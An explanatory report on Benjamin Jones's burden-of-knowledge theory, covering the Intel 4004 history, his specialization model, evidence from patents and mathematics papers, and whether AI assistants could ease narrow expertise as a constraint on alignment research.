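# Does the burden of knowledge slow alignment research, and can AI assistance relieve it?

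## What the burden of knowledge is and why it might matter for alignment

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before they can add something new to a field. The idea comes from the economics of innovation. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), Benjamin Jones based it on two observations. The first is that nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, the point in a field beyond which nothing is yet known, so every researcher has to study before contributing. The second is that each discovery adds to what later students have to learn.

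People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer working years for discovery. Or they can master a smaller area, which gets them to a frontier sooner but leaves them needing colleagues to finish what they start. *Depth of knowledge* is how much one must learn in a specialty to reach its frontier. *Breadth of expertise* is how many different specialties one person commands at the frontier. If depth doubles and the amount of study stays the same, breadth halves. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) read out a 1932 passage in which Einstein lamented that science had grown far deeper but the human capacity to absorb it had not, so each investigator had to retreat into a smaller and smaller section.

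### The microprocessor

Jones's example is the microprocessor, a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, asked Intel, then less than a year old and focused mainly on memory chips, to make the chips for a new line of calculators. Ted Hoff, who ran Intel's applications research, thought Busicom's design was too complicated. He proposed building a small general-purpose computer and programming it to act like a calculator. His design needed four chips instead of twelve, and one of the four, the 4004, was the microprocessor.

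Hoff had a Stanford doctorate and years of experience with computer systems, but Aspray (1997) notes in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor* that he was, by his own admission, no chip designer. Neither he nor his colleague Stanley Mazor knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip. When Busicom's engineer Masatoshi Shima returned to California in April 1970 to check on progress, he found almost none. Intel had moved Hoff to another contract and given the project to a team with experience in memory rather than logic. The company took six months to hire someone with the right experience, Federico Faggin, a physicist who had helped develop a new process for making dense, fast chips at Fairchild Semiconductor. Faggin settled the remaining architectural questions, drew up the final logic and circuits, and devised a new way of laying out the chips, often working twelve or sixteen hours a day.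 Busicom received full sets of the chips in March 1971. Jones describes the inspiration as one person's, but several people were needed to produce the invention.

The full history is more complicated than this lesson suggests. According to the account Jones quotes, Faggin was probably the only person in the world who could have taken the next step. Aspray makes the weaker claim that qualified designers were scarce, and also attributes the delay to causes unrelated to anyone's knowledge. Scarce expertise also did some good. Robert Noyce, Intel's president, recalled that the company had only four or five circuit designers and could not spare them for Busicom's design, and that this pushed Hoff to look for a simpler one.

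Shima, who had drawn up most of Busicom's original logic, had a degree in organic chemistry. He had learned electronics from textbooks and a one-month course, and within about two years of joining Busicom he had designed a calculator that the company sold successfully. The logic of electronic calculators was a new subject, so a newcomer could reach its frontier quickly. But his short training left him unaware that the chip industry had standard packages, so he designed for larger ones.

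### Scarce ideas and awkward teams

The same episode helps separate the burden of knowledge from two other things that slow research. One is that researchers make the easy discoveries first and the rest are harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". Intel didn't have this problem, because many people already had the idea of a computer on a chip, though very few could carry it out. Engineers at several companies were discussing it, Hoff knew of some of their work, and Faggin later said that it took no genius to see it coming.

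The burden of knowledge and fishing out are hard to tell apart in national statistics. Either would explain why countries employ ever more researchers without getting faster productivity growth, and in Jones's growth model they affect the growth rate in much the same way. Jones allows that a rising burden of knowledge may be the mechanism behind what looks like fishing out. But the two need different remedies. A tool that supplies missing expertise should help a researcher whose expertise is too narrow. It would help much less in a field where the remaining discoveries are hard even for someone who knows everything relevant.

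The burden of knowledge is also easy to confuse with the difficulty of coordinating teams. Specialists have to find one another, explain themselves and agree on a plan. For about two months in 1969, Shima and Hoff worked on rival designs at the same company, each unconvinced by the other's. According to Aspray, part of the six-month delay in hiring Faggin apparently came from the reluctance of Les Vadasz, the head of the design team, who had clashed with Faggin at Fairchild. The two problems are connected, because narrow experts need teams, but they are separate. Jones's model assumes that teams form and run without friction, and even then narrower experts have fewer ideas because they have less knowledge to combine.

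### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and on checking whether they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also counts avoiding harmful side effects and keeping systems under human control as part of the task, in AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The work is of several kinds, and Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a useful division:

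- *Empirical research* is the design and running of experiments, for instance to learn which training methods raise a model's score on a test of alignment.
- *Conceptual research* is theory and judgement about what "aligned" should mean, how to get there and how to measure it.
- *Direct work* makes a particular AI system more aligned. Someone might audit the data that will go into its training, or supervise the training as it runs. Cotton-Barratt compares this to engineering and the experiments to science.

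The categories overlap. In practice, the people who run alignment experiments also design the tests, which are often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt still classifies test design as conceptual research because he is thinking about automation. An AI agent can work towards a score once somebody has defined it, but there is no comparable signal of progress for working out whether the score is the right one.

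If alignment research has a burden of knowledge, breadth is a more likely source than depth. The field is young and has had little time to build up a long literature of its own, and its newcomers may be in something like Shima's position. But its research spans many disciplines. The 60 projects that AISI announced, out of more than 800 applications, range from mathematics and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn from data) to economics and cognitive science. In one, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, hoping to make the outcome easier to predict. Few people could referee both projects. *Our priority research areas*, the AISI research agenda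 behind the programme, sorts its open questions by discipline and advises readers to skip to their own areas.

A funder's portfolio is only weak evidence that narrow expertise is slowing the field, though. It shows that people in many disciplines think they can contribute, and that AISI agrees, but an economist can do good work on incentives without knowing anything about optimisers. Narrow expertise becomes a limit only when an important result needs both kinds of knowledge, either in one person or in a team that someone has to realise is needed and then assemble.

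### The range of AI help

Researchers now use AI to review literature, write code, build datasets and edit drafts, among other tasks (Jones 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*). An *AI research assistant* is an AI system that does such work under human direction. It might only suggest papers to read, or it might write and run the code for an experiment that the researcher specifies. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described agents that search the literature, propose a remedy for a failure such as deception, train a model with it and test the result.

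Large language models might ease the burden of knowledge because developers train them on nearly all the text they can get. In 2008, Jones named two ways out of the burden. New opportunities might open up fast enough to offset it, or a scientific revolution might simplify what there is to learn. He added that better education could help, but he did not list machines that learn from vast amounts of text. By 2025, he was suggesting that AI might overcome the creative limits of individual people by combining knowledge from many fields.

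Early evidence from science as a whole does not show researchers becoming generalists. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that members of newly formed teams take part in fewer of a project's tasks than before and specialise more, while established teams have changed relatively little. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), which covers 2010 to 2025, describes researchers who still build focused knowledge themselves and get variety from their collaborators and the sources they use. Neither paper studies alignment, but both count against assuming that scientists will use AI assistants to broaden their expertise, since the assistants can also make it easier to stay specialised.

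### Relieved or moved

This report addresses whether breadth of expertise is what limits alignment progress now and, if so, whether AI helps remove that limit. These questions need separate answers. AI might speed up alignment research by supplying cheap labour, even if narrow expertise was never the obstacle. Or it might make every alignment researcher a passable economist and mathematician without speeding up progress, because the limit is something else, such as computing power or the lack of a trustworthy test of whether a model is safe.

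A limit is *relieved* when researchers produce more sound results for the same effort, and *moved* when the effort saved reappears in another task. Both can happen at once. Suppose a project takes ten days of background study and ten days of checking, and AI cuts the study to nothing. This relieves the limit, because output per day doubles, but output can't rise any further until checking gets faster. Jones likewise argues that making researchers infinitely productive at half their tasks, with no change to the rest, would only double their overall speed if the tasks depend on one another as strongly as he thinks they typically do in science. If the checking instead grows to twenty days, because the researcher now has to vet claims from an unfamiliar subject, the project still takes twenty days, so the limit has moved without being relieved.

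Something like this has already happened in economics. Jones reckons that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, and the calculation is central to economists' work. Yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He concedes that nobody has a good measure of how fast economics advances, so the example is only suggestive, but the gap is so large that a rough measure would probably be enough to show it.

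It is also hard to measure how much AI helps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). Their median estimate of how much AI sped up their tasks was three times, but their median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR attributes the gap to people taking on tasks because AI has made them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a researcher a long time and matters little to the project. Even the lower estimates may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, and METR's own staff, who know that result, gave the lowest estimates of value in the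 survey. The survey also defined value as whatever the worker, the team or its leaders would find valuable, so a result could count as valuable and still be wrong.

The word "sound" in the definition of relief matters because language models make mistakes. Jones observes that these mistakes are especially hard to catch outside one's own expertise, which is where a narrow researcher most wants help. Someone who no longer has to learn a second field to use it may still have to learn a fair amount of it to check the assistant's work. In alignment, Cotton-Barratt thinks that a lot of automated experimental work may well arrive before good automation of the other kinds of work, and that this makes it more urgent to specify what the experiments should measure. In that case, the hours researchers save on experiments would go into conceptual work, where progress is much harder to judge.

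## How accumulated knowledge leads to specialization and teams

Jones set out the burden of knowledge as a mathematical model in a 2005 working paper and published a revised version in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2009. In the model, people decide at birth whether to become ordinary workers or innovators, and innovators also decide what to learn. Jones uses these choices to work out how much innovators study, how narrowly they specialize, how large their teams are and how fast the economy grows. He compares the results with records of about two million US patents.

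### The circle of knowledge

In the model, each invention belongs to an area of application that rests on foundational knowledge. For example, aeroplanes need fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science, while drugs need immunology, protein synthesis and bioinformatics. Jones represents the foundations of one area as a circle with a circumference of 1, on which each point is a type of knowledge. The depth of knowledge, D, is the total amount there is to learn around the whole circle.

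Innovators choose an area, a starting point on its circle and a breadth of expertise, b, which is the length of the arc they master from that point. Someone with b = 0.3 has reached the frontier on 30% of the circle, and has had to learn an amount b × D to get there. The cost of that education is

E = (bD)^ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost climbs. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. If ε is 2, it costs four times as much.

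Jones models depth, the amount there is to learn in an area, as D = D̂X^δ, where X is the economy's productivity, D̂ is a constant that is larger for some areas than for others, and δ (delta) sets how fast depth rises with productivity. If δ is 1, depth doubles when productivity doubles. In the working paper, Jones also allows δ to be negative, which would mean that depth falls as productivity rises because new ideas mostly replace or simplify old ones.

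In a made-up example, D is 10 and each person can learn 3 units of knowledge. Each person then covers 30% of the circle, and a project that needs 60% of it takes two people. If D doubles to 20 and people still learn 3 units, each covers only 15%, and the same project takes four people, even though they are as able and hardworking as before.

The working paper lets projects vary in size, as in this example. The published version makes the stricter and simpler assumption that every idea requires the whole circle, so the smallest possible team is 1/b, rounded up. Under that assumption, the same doubling of depth raises the minimum from four people to seven.

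### Having ideas and carrying them out

Trained innovators have ideas at a rate that depends on what they know, how many others know the same things, and how promising their area is:

rate of ideas = Â × X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

The last term matters most for the burden of knowledge. Since β (beta) is positive, people with broader knowledge, who have more to combine, have more ideas. If β were 0.5, halving someone's breadth would reduce their number of ideas by about 29%.

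L is the number of living innovators who chose the same starting point, and σ (sigma), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much they duplicate one another. If σ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of people in a specialty only doubles their total number of new ideas. Â is larger in "hot" areas than in cold ones. χ (chi) measures how past progress affects the supply of ideas. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they leave fewer ideas to find.

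People with an idea then recruit the fewest colleagues who can cover the rest of the circle, from their own generation where possible, and keep all the profit. The necessary colleagues always exist, because a gap on the circle would be so lucrative that somebody would train to fill it. The model therefore has no hiring delays like the six-month wait for Faggin.

Recruiting is free in Jones's model, so large teams carry no penalty and narrowing does harm only through the b^β term. Jones deliberately leaves out the friction of teamwork to get a benchmark, and notes that breadth would be worth even more if teams were costly to assemble. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) suggests that they are costly, because specialization makes team members depend more heavily on one another and coordination costs rise as a society spreads its knowledge over more people. If that is right, Jones's model understates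 the harm from narrowing.

Expertise can also narrow without teams growing, because people with narrower training may think of narrower projects. In the example, the project still needed 60% of the circle after depth doubled. If halving people's breadth had also shrunk their projects to 30% of the circle, two people would still have been enough. In an appendix to the working paper, Jones finds that teams grow only if the range of people's ideas shrinks more slowly than the range of their expertise. So a field full of small teams might have broad researchers, or narrow ones who never think of projects that need a larger team.

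### Choosing how much to learn

The example held the learning budget fixed, but innovators in the model choose it. An extra 1% of breadth brings them about β% more ideas, and so β% more income, while adding about ε% to the cost of their education. They stop where the gain equals the cost, which happens when

β × lifetime income from ideas = ε × cost of education

Education therefore takes a fixed share, β/ε, of what innovators earn from their ideas. If β is 0.5 and ε is 2, the share is a quarter. (Jones assumes that β is smaller than ε. Otherwise there would be no sensible stopping point.)

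In the model, ideas become more valuable as the economy grows, so innovators earn more. Because the share they spend on education is fixed, that spending rises in proportion, and people study more even if there is nothing extra to learn. Longer training is therefore not by itself a sign of a rising burden of knowledge.

People also become narrower only if knowledge deepens faster than they increase their learning. If productivity grows at a rate g, the amount that each generation learns grows at g/ε and depth grows at δg, so breadth shrinks only when δ is greater than 1/ε. Evidence of a rising burden would therefore be that people learn more than their predecessors and still know a smaller part of the field. Jones thinks this combination is hard to explain any other way, because people who learn more about a subject that isn't growing ought to become broader.

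### What follows for growth

Adding up everyone's ideas gives the long-run growth rate of productivity:

g = g_L × (1 − σ) / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where g_L is the growth rate of the population, and so of the number of innovators. The burden of knowledge is the term β(δ − 1/ε), which combines how fast expertise narrows with how much narrowing hurts.

This example uses σ = 0.5, χ = 0, β = 0.5 and ε = 1, again for illustration, and assumes the population grows by 1.2% a year. If δ is 1, depth and learning rise together, breadth stays constant and productivity grows by 0.6% a year. If δ is 2, breadth shrinks and productivity growth drops by a third, to a steady 0.4% a year. Each innovator contributes less than those in the previous generation did, but the growing number of innovators offsets this. Without population growth, the formula gives no productivity growth.

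Growth statistics can't separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out, because lowering χ by 0.5 has the same effect on g as raising the burden term by 0.5. Telling them apart requires data on what individual innovators do.

In the main model, people pay for education at the start of life, but it takes no time. Jones's working paper includes an extended version in which learning more also means starting work later. The predictions about study, breadth and teams still hold, but growth slows further because a longer education shortens careers. This extended version is the one to compare with the evidence on inventors' ages.

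### Six facts about inventors

Jones uses every utility patent that the US patent office granted from 1975 to 1999, about 2.1 million. The records list each patent's inventors and the earlier patents it cites. He follows inventors from patent to patent by matching their names. He reports three trends over time and three comparisons between deep and shallow areas of knowledge.

| | Over time | In deeper areas of knowledge |
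|---|---|---|
| Team size | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors per patent | Larger |
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years a decade | Almost no difference |
| Specialization | Up about 6% a decade | Greater |

**Team size** is the most reliable of the three measures, since it only requires counting the names on a patent. It rose 35% over the period. The increase appears in all 36 of Jones's technological categories and for all seven types of owner, from corporations to governments, so it isn't due to a shift towards fields that always had big teams. Team size rose faster for patents from the United States (about 17% a decade) than for foreign ones (about 8%).

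In the working paper, Jones connects this to a puzzle about research productivity. Patents per American research worker had fallen by about half since 1975, yet the time between an inventor's successive patents showed no clear upward trend. He suggests that the extra workers had gone into bigger teams. Bigger teams can explain only part of the fall, because if teams grow by 35% and every inventor appears on patents as often as before, patents per inventor fall by about a quarter, not half.

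Jones uses age at first invention as a proxy for the length of education. He argues that the two match closely because the gaps between an inventor's later patents are short and have no trend, which suggests that people don't spend long between finishing their education and inventing something. Patents don't record ages, so he had to look inventors up on AnyBirthday.com, which required a name and a zip code. The patent records gave zip codes almost exclusively for inventors who still owned the rights when the patent was granted, and most inventors have signed those rights over to an employer by then.

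The resulting sample has 56,281 people, or 7.5% of US inventors, and over-represents those who at some point worked independently. Jones makes a reasonable case that this does little harm. The same people assigned 66% of their other patents to American companies and similar organisations, not far below the 73% for US patents in general, and controlling for ownership does not change the age trend. The trend is based on a much smaller group, the 6,541 people who first appeared in the records in 1985 or later and were between 25 and 35 at the time.

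Jones chose that window to avoid mistaking an older inventor's later patent for a first one, since the records he used don't name inventors before 1975. But the window leaves out many people. According to Brandeis University's *The age of invention*, 22% of first-time patent filers are over 50. Jones finds no upward trend in windows that begin at 35, so his result applies to people who start young.

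A later and much larger study, *Invention and the Life Course* (Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, 2021), found the opposite trend. It used online directories to collect ages for more than a million inventors, covering patents granted from 1976 to 2018. Its matches are also imperfect, since only about 30% of the ages agreed across at least three sources. Among inventors with more than one patent, the age at first patent was lower in the most recent decade than in the decade before. This doesn't contradict Jones, whose data stop in 1999, but it means his trend can't be assumed to continue to the present.

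Kaltenberg and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The patent office may have lowered its standards, so that people succeed sooner. Or larger teams may have made it easier for junior members to be named on a patent. The second possibility would make age a less reliable measure of training. A rising burden of knowledge should produce larger teams, and if larger teams bring forward the first patent, the burden would lower the age that is supposed to rise with it. On the other hand, if young inventors really have been learning less, that could explain narrower expertise in recent years without any growth in knowledge, so Jones's inference works only while people are learning more.

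**Specialization** is the hardest to observe because the patent office assigns technological classes to patents, not people. Jones measures how often consecutive patents by an inventor working alone fall into different classes, out of 414. He excludes teams because a narrow inventor can easily move to a new field by joining people who know it. He also keeps only pairs of patents that were applied for within three years of each other and granted within three years of application. Without these limits, the later years would show fewer switches because the records end in 1999 and slow switchers would be missing. The limits confine the analysis to 1975–1993 and to fairly prolific inventors.

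On average these solo inventors changed class 53.5% of the time, and the rate fell by a little over three percentage points a decade, which gives the 6% figure. It fell in 34 of the 36 technological categories, though the decline was statistically significant in only 20. Since solo inventors changed class more than half the time, either the classes are very narrow or these inventors were less specialized than the phrase "death of the Renaissance man" suggests.

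This measure calls for caution for two reasons. First, as teams take over, the people who still invent alone may become less typical, and a change in who they are could look like a change in how specialised inventors are. Second, people also stay in their fields for reasons unrelated to what they know. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who try to change discipline are at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions, before they have had time to build up much expertise or reputation that a move could waste. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove roughly three quarters of the disadvantage. The letter itself doesn't add to the applicant's knowledge, although applicants who can get one may already know more about the field. Inventors need employers and investors, who may be just as wary of outsiders as admissions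 committees are.

All three measures rely on patents, which record inventions that somebody thought worth protecting, so they leave out most theoretical work and most of what scientists publish. The work they cover is closer to engineering than to the conceptual side of alignment research.

### Measuring depth

To compare areas, Jones measures how much knowledge an invention builds on by counting the patents that its patent cites, the patents that those cite, and so on back to 1975. He takes the logarithm of the total so that a few patents with enormous totals don't dominate, and compares each patent with others from the same year.

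Patents with larger citation trees have larger teams. Jones estimates that a patent whose tree is one standard deviation larger than average has about 0.15 more inventors. The difference is similarly modest over most of the range, but it rises to a whole person for the very largest trees. He also controls for the number of direct citations, in case big teams have larger trees simply because they cite more, and the relationship becomes slightly stronger.

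Solo inventors with larger trees behind their patents also change class less often, by about 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in tree size. In 2005 Jones gave this result less weight than the others. The trees contain only recent patents, so a large tree may mark a field where inventions have recently come easily, and people don't leave such a field even if they could. The published version omits this warning, but the objection still seems valid.

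### Why deeper fields don't take longer to enter

Surprisingly, people in deep fields spend hardly any longer in training. The average age at first invention is about 29 in 31 of the 36 technological categories. Inventors of drugs start at 29.9 on average and inventors of amusement devices at 29.5, even though drug patents average 2.91 inventors and amusement patents 1.41. A citation tree one standard deviation larger is associated with a first invention at most 0.1 years later.

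In the model this happens because people can choose their field. Suppose drugs and amusement devices offered equally good ideas, but drugs were twice as deep. With the same amount of study, an innovator could cover twice as much of the amusement circle as of the drug circle, and so would have more ideas and earn more. New innovators would therefore go into amusement devices. As more did, they would duplicate more of one another's work, and incomes there would fall until the two fields paid the same. With β and σ both at 0.5, incomes are equal when amusement devices have twice as many innovators as drugs.

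Once incomes are equal, everyone gets the same amount of education, because everyone spends the same share of their income on it. Differences in depth between fields therefore lead only to differences in breadth. People in drugs learn as much as people in amusement devices, but what they learn covers half as much of their circle, so they need more colleagues. A hot field's better opportunities attract people until crowding cancels the advantage, and they end up with no more education or breadth than they would have had in a cold field of the same depth.

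The explanation is elegant, but the fact it explains may be weaker than it looks. The field averages include only inventors who were between 23 and 33 at their first patent, and averages within a ten-year window can't differ much. When Jones moves the window up by two years, the overall average rises from 29.3 to 31.0, so the average depends heavily on the window. If many people in some deep field didn't make their first invention until 38, the sample would exclude them and its average wouldn't rise. Jones reports that the result holds for other windows, but the windows in his tables are all ten years long or shorter.

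It is also unclear whether the theory came before the finding that training is equal across fields. The working paper presents equal training as a prediction that the data confirmed, while the published version presents it as a surprising fact and then builds a model to explain it. A confirmed prediction would support the theory more strongly than an explanation devised afterward.

### What to expect in a young field

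Taken at face value, the model implies that people in a field with little to learn will study about as long as anyone else, but will cover more of their field, work in smaller teams and have more rivals. Time spent in education would therefore be a poor measure of whether alignment researchers or biologists face the heavier burden. Breadth of expertise and team size would be more informative.

Shima already had a degree in another subject when he made his quick start in calculator design. Only the last part of his education was short, so his case isn't a counterexample. The model doesn't cover careers like his, because its innovators choose a field at birth and never leave it. It also assumes that anyone can enter whichever field pays best. Where a few employers and funders decide how many researchers a field will have, incomes may not even out across fields, and then there is no reason for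 the length of training to even out either.

A young field can still require a lot of foundational knowledge. Jones's D measures all the foundational knowledge an area of application requires, including what older disciplines have contributed. The first aeroplane designers, for example, founded a new field but relied on existing mechanics. If the important problems in alignment each draw on several disciplines, the field's circle was large from the beginning, but if each draws on only one, researchers can treat the field as several small circles.

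The size of alignment teams alone would not settle which of these two pictures is right. We would expect small teams if the problems were narrow, but also if the problems were broad and researchers, each trained in a small area, had thought only of the narrow ones.

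## Whether the burden of knowledge is what slows science

Team size can't show whether the burden of knowledge slows science as a whole either, because teams can grow for many reasons. People who think it does are claiming that teams and specialization have grown, that accumulated knowledge caused that growth, and that progress is slower as a result. No one seriously disputes that teams have grown. There is one good test of the cause, in mathematics. The evidence that the burden accounts for much of the slowdown is considerably weaker.

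### How far teams and specialization have grown

Jones's patent records cover only inventors, but in 2007 he, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi published a study of team sizes on 19.9 million academic papers. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields of science and engineering, in all 54 subfields of social science, and in 24 of the 27 in the arts and humanities, where people working alone still wrote more than 90% of papers. Even in mathematics, which needs little equipment and has a reputation for solitary work, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%.

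Team papers also attract more citations than solo ones, and their lead has grown. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, a lone author in those fields was more likely than a team to write one of the most highly cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo one to reach 1,000 citations. Teams have more people to cite their own work, but excluding self-citations shrinks the lead by only 5–10%. However, a typical team paper has more than three authors, so twice the citations per paper means fewer citations per author, and we can't tell from these figures whether each researcher is achieving more or less than before.

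The best records of specialization come from mathematics, broadly defined to include theoretical physics, economics and computer science. The American Mathematical Society assigns every paper to one of 63 fields by its content, and Borjas and Doran used these labels to follow 221,843 people in *The Specialization of Scientists*. Those who began publishing in the late 1940s worked in an average of about 3.8 fields over the next 30 years, compared with about 2.9 for those who began in the late 1970s. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 40%, but these averages make it about a quarter.) The average time to reach a third field rose from 18 years for people who started between 1945 and 1956 to about 30 years for those who started between 1969 and 1980.

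The narrowing then stopped. Mathematicians who started after about 1990 published in as many fields in their first ten years as those just before them, or even slightly more. Borjas and Doran suspect that teamwork is the reason. The more authors a paper has, the more likely it is to be in a field that is new to any one of them, and people who enter a field this way often publish in it again on their own. If the burden of knowledge was the main reason for the narrowing, it should have continued, because mathematical knowledge kept growing after 1990. Either teamwork was offsetting a rising burden, or the burden was never the main reason.

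### What made teams grow

Several things besides the burden of knowledge could have made research teams larger. Physicists have to share particle accelerators. Email and cheap travel made it easier to work with people far away. Laboratories now list people as authors whom they would once have thanked in the acknowledgements. Researchers who must publish more to win promotion can spread their risk by joining several projects.

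Costly equipment can't explain the trend in mathematics, economics or sociology, where Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found that teams had grown nearly as fast as in laboratory sciences. Cheap communication is harder to rule out, because it arrived in the same decades that knowledge was accumulating. Separating the two effects requires a sudden increase in knowledge that affected some subfields and left others largely unaffected, as happened when the Soviet Union collapsed.

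Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted their travel, their publications abroad and their access to foreign journals, and few Western researchers could read Russian. When the restrictions ended around 1990, decades of results quickly reached the West. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet mathematician, Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

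The inflow was much larger in some subfields than in others, and Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used this difference as a natural experiment in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* They took a ranking of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s, and compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (commutative rings, manifolds and geometry). They excluded every paper with a Soviet author so that the result wouldn't simply reflect Westerners collaborating with newly free colleagues, which left about 133,500 papers from 1970 to 2010.

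| Authors per paper | Two decades before 1990 | Two decades after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields where Soviet work was strongest | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Subfields where it was weakest | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, but about 8% more where the Soviet results had arrived in bulk. The gap between the groups was stable from 1971 to 1990, then widened. It took about eight years to become statistically significant and was still widening at the end of the data. Email, equipment and rules about credit explain this pattern poorly, since there is no obvious reason why any of them should have changed more for integral equations than for commutative rings, or why that difference should have begun in 1990.

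The burden of knowledge also implies that researchers in the affected subfields became narrower, and they did. Agrawal and colleagues counted the subcategories in which each author had published over the previous five years. After 1990 the number fell by 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the others. Among authors exactly five years into their careers, it fell by 6% more, but within the same individuals over time, the extra fall was only about 1%. So most of the narrowing seems to have come from changes in who was publishing, including a narrower new generation, and little of it from established mathematicians reducing their own breadth. That fits the theory, in which people choose their breadth while they train.

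The most serious rival explanation for the growth in team size is that Soviet mathematicians emigrated and competed with Americans and Europeans for jobs and journal space, which may have led worried mathematicians to seek safety in joint projects. Few of the emigrants went to Japan, but in Japanese journals, teams in the Soviet-rich subfields still grew about 7% more. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), the published version of the study, also reports the effect in other countries outside the United States. These checks weaken the rival explanation but don't rule it out, because the market for mathematicians is partly global.

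The 8% figure is also statistically uncertain, because it compares only six subfields and the usual margins of error are unreliable with so few groups. When Agrawal and colleagues compare the top three, five or ten subfields with all the rest, the effect drops to 4–5% but remains significant. When they use the whole ranking from 1 to 33, it is significant only in the Japanese data. One would expect the effect to rise steadily with the size of the inflow, so this result weakens the evidence somewhat, but the broader comparisons still make a real effect likely.

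Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the inflow explains 24% of team growth, which is the extra 8% divided by the total 33%. This may be too low, because ordinary growth in knowledge enlarged teams in both groups, and the comparison doesn't capture that effect. It may also be too high for normal times, because researchers might absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one. In fields that depend on expensive equipment, knowledge probably explains a smaller share than in mathematics. The estimate suggests that accumulated knowledge is a substantial cause of larger teams, though one of several.

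Other evidence on the cause is less direct. For *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) collected records on 48,851 people who published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in these journals rose, as did the number of co-authors and the number of references in single-author papers, which is meant to measure how much earlier work one person has had to digest. Brendel's dissertation, *Die Last des Wissens* (2018), estimates that the number of references in a mathematician's first paper, when written alone, rose by a little over a quarter of a reference a year between 1960 and 2009, or about 14 in all.

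A rising burden would produce these trends, but each has another plausible cause. Better search tools make it easier to find things to cite. Competition for limited pages in leading journals would raise the age at which people first publish there, even if they had no more to learn than their predecessors. Brendel's data also give reason to doubt that reference counts track how much scientists need to know. In the journal *Science*, first papers by single authors have cited fewer works since about 1991, and it is hard to believe that scientists have needed to know less since then.

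Borjas and Doran tried to rule out another explanation for narrowing, Adam Smith's idea that people specialize more when there are more people to trade with. Mathematicians do work in fewer fields in countries with more mathematicians, but the difference is small. They estimate that a fivefold increase in the number of mathematicians would reduce the average number of fields each works in by 0.14, about a sixth of the fall from 3.8 to 2.9. Their counts show that the number of mathematicians rose more than sevenfold between the 1950s and the 1990s, which would account for about a fifth of the fall. They name the burden of knowledge as a likely explanation for the rest, but only by elimination.

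The link between narrowing expertise and team size looks weaker in recent years. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* estimates that teams in its sample grew by 37% from 2010 to 2022, while the breadth of established researchers hardly changed. If that is right, something other than narrowing explains much of this growth.

### Falling research productivity

The claim that science is slowing rests largely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020). (This Jones is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones of the burden-of-knowledge model.) The paper defines research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. That pace held for decades, but maintaining it came to require more than 18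 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much.

Clancy notes in *Innovation (mostly) gets harder* that the paper is famous more for finding the same pattern in one area after another than for its test of growth theory. A blog summary, *Ideas are getting harder to find*, reports that in the American economy since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. These figures imply that growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate despite the increase in effort.

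Anything that reduces what the average researcher adds to growth will lower the ratio, so the ratio doesn't show which cause is responsible. Researchers might be spending longer in training or duplicating one another's work, or they might have as many good ideas as ever but find it harder to turn them into products. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of the burden hypothesis, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster, which could be due to drag, a hill, a rough road or a failing engine.

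Fishing out, in which researchers make the easy discoveries first, is another possible explanation for the slowdown. The blog Cold Takes calls it "innovation as mining" and applies it to art as well as science. Its application to art is contentious, since a new symphony can sound good even if someone has already written a better one. But if great music has become harder to write, the reason is unlikely to be that composers have more to study. Fishing out could be the reason instead, and it could also be slowing science alongside the burden of knowledge.

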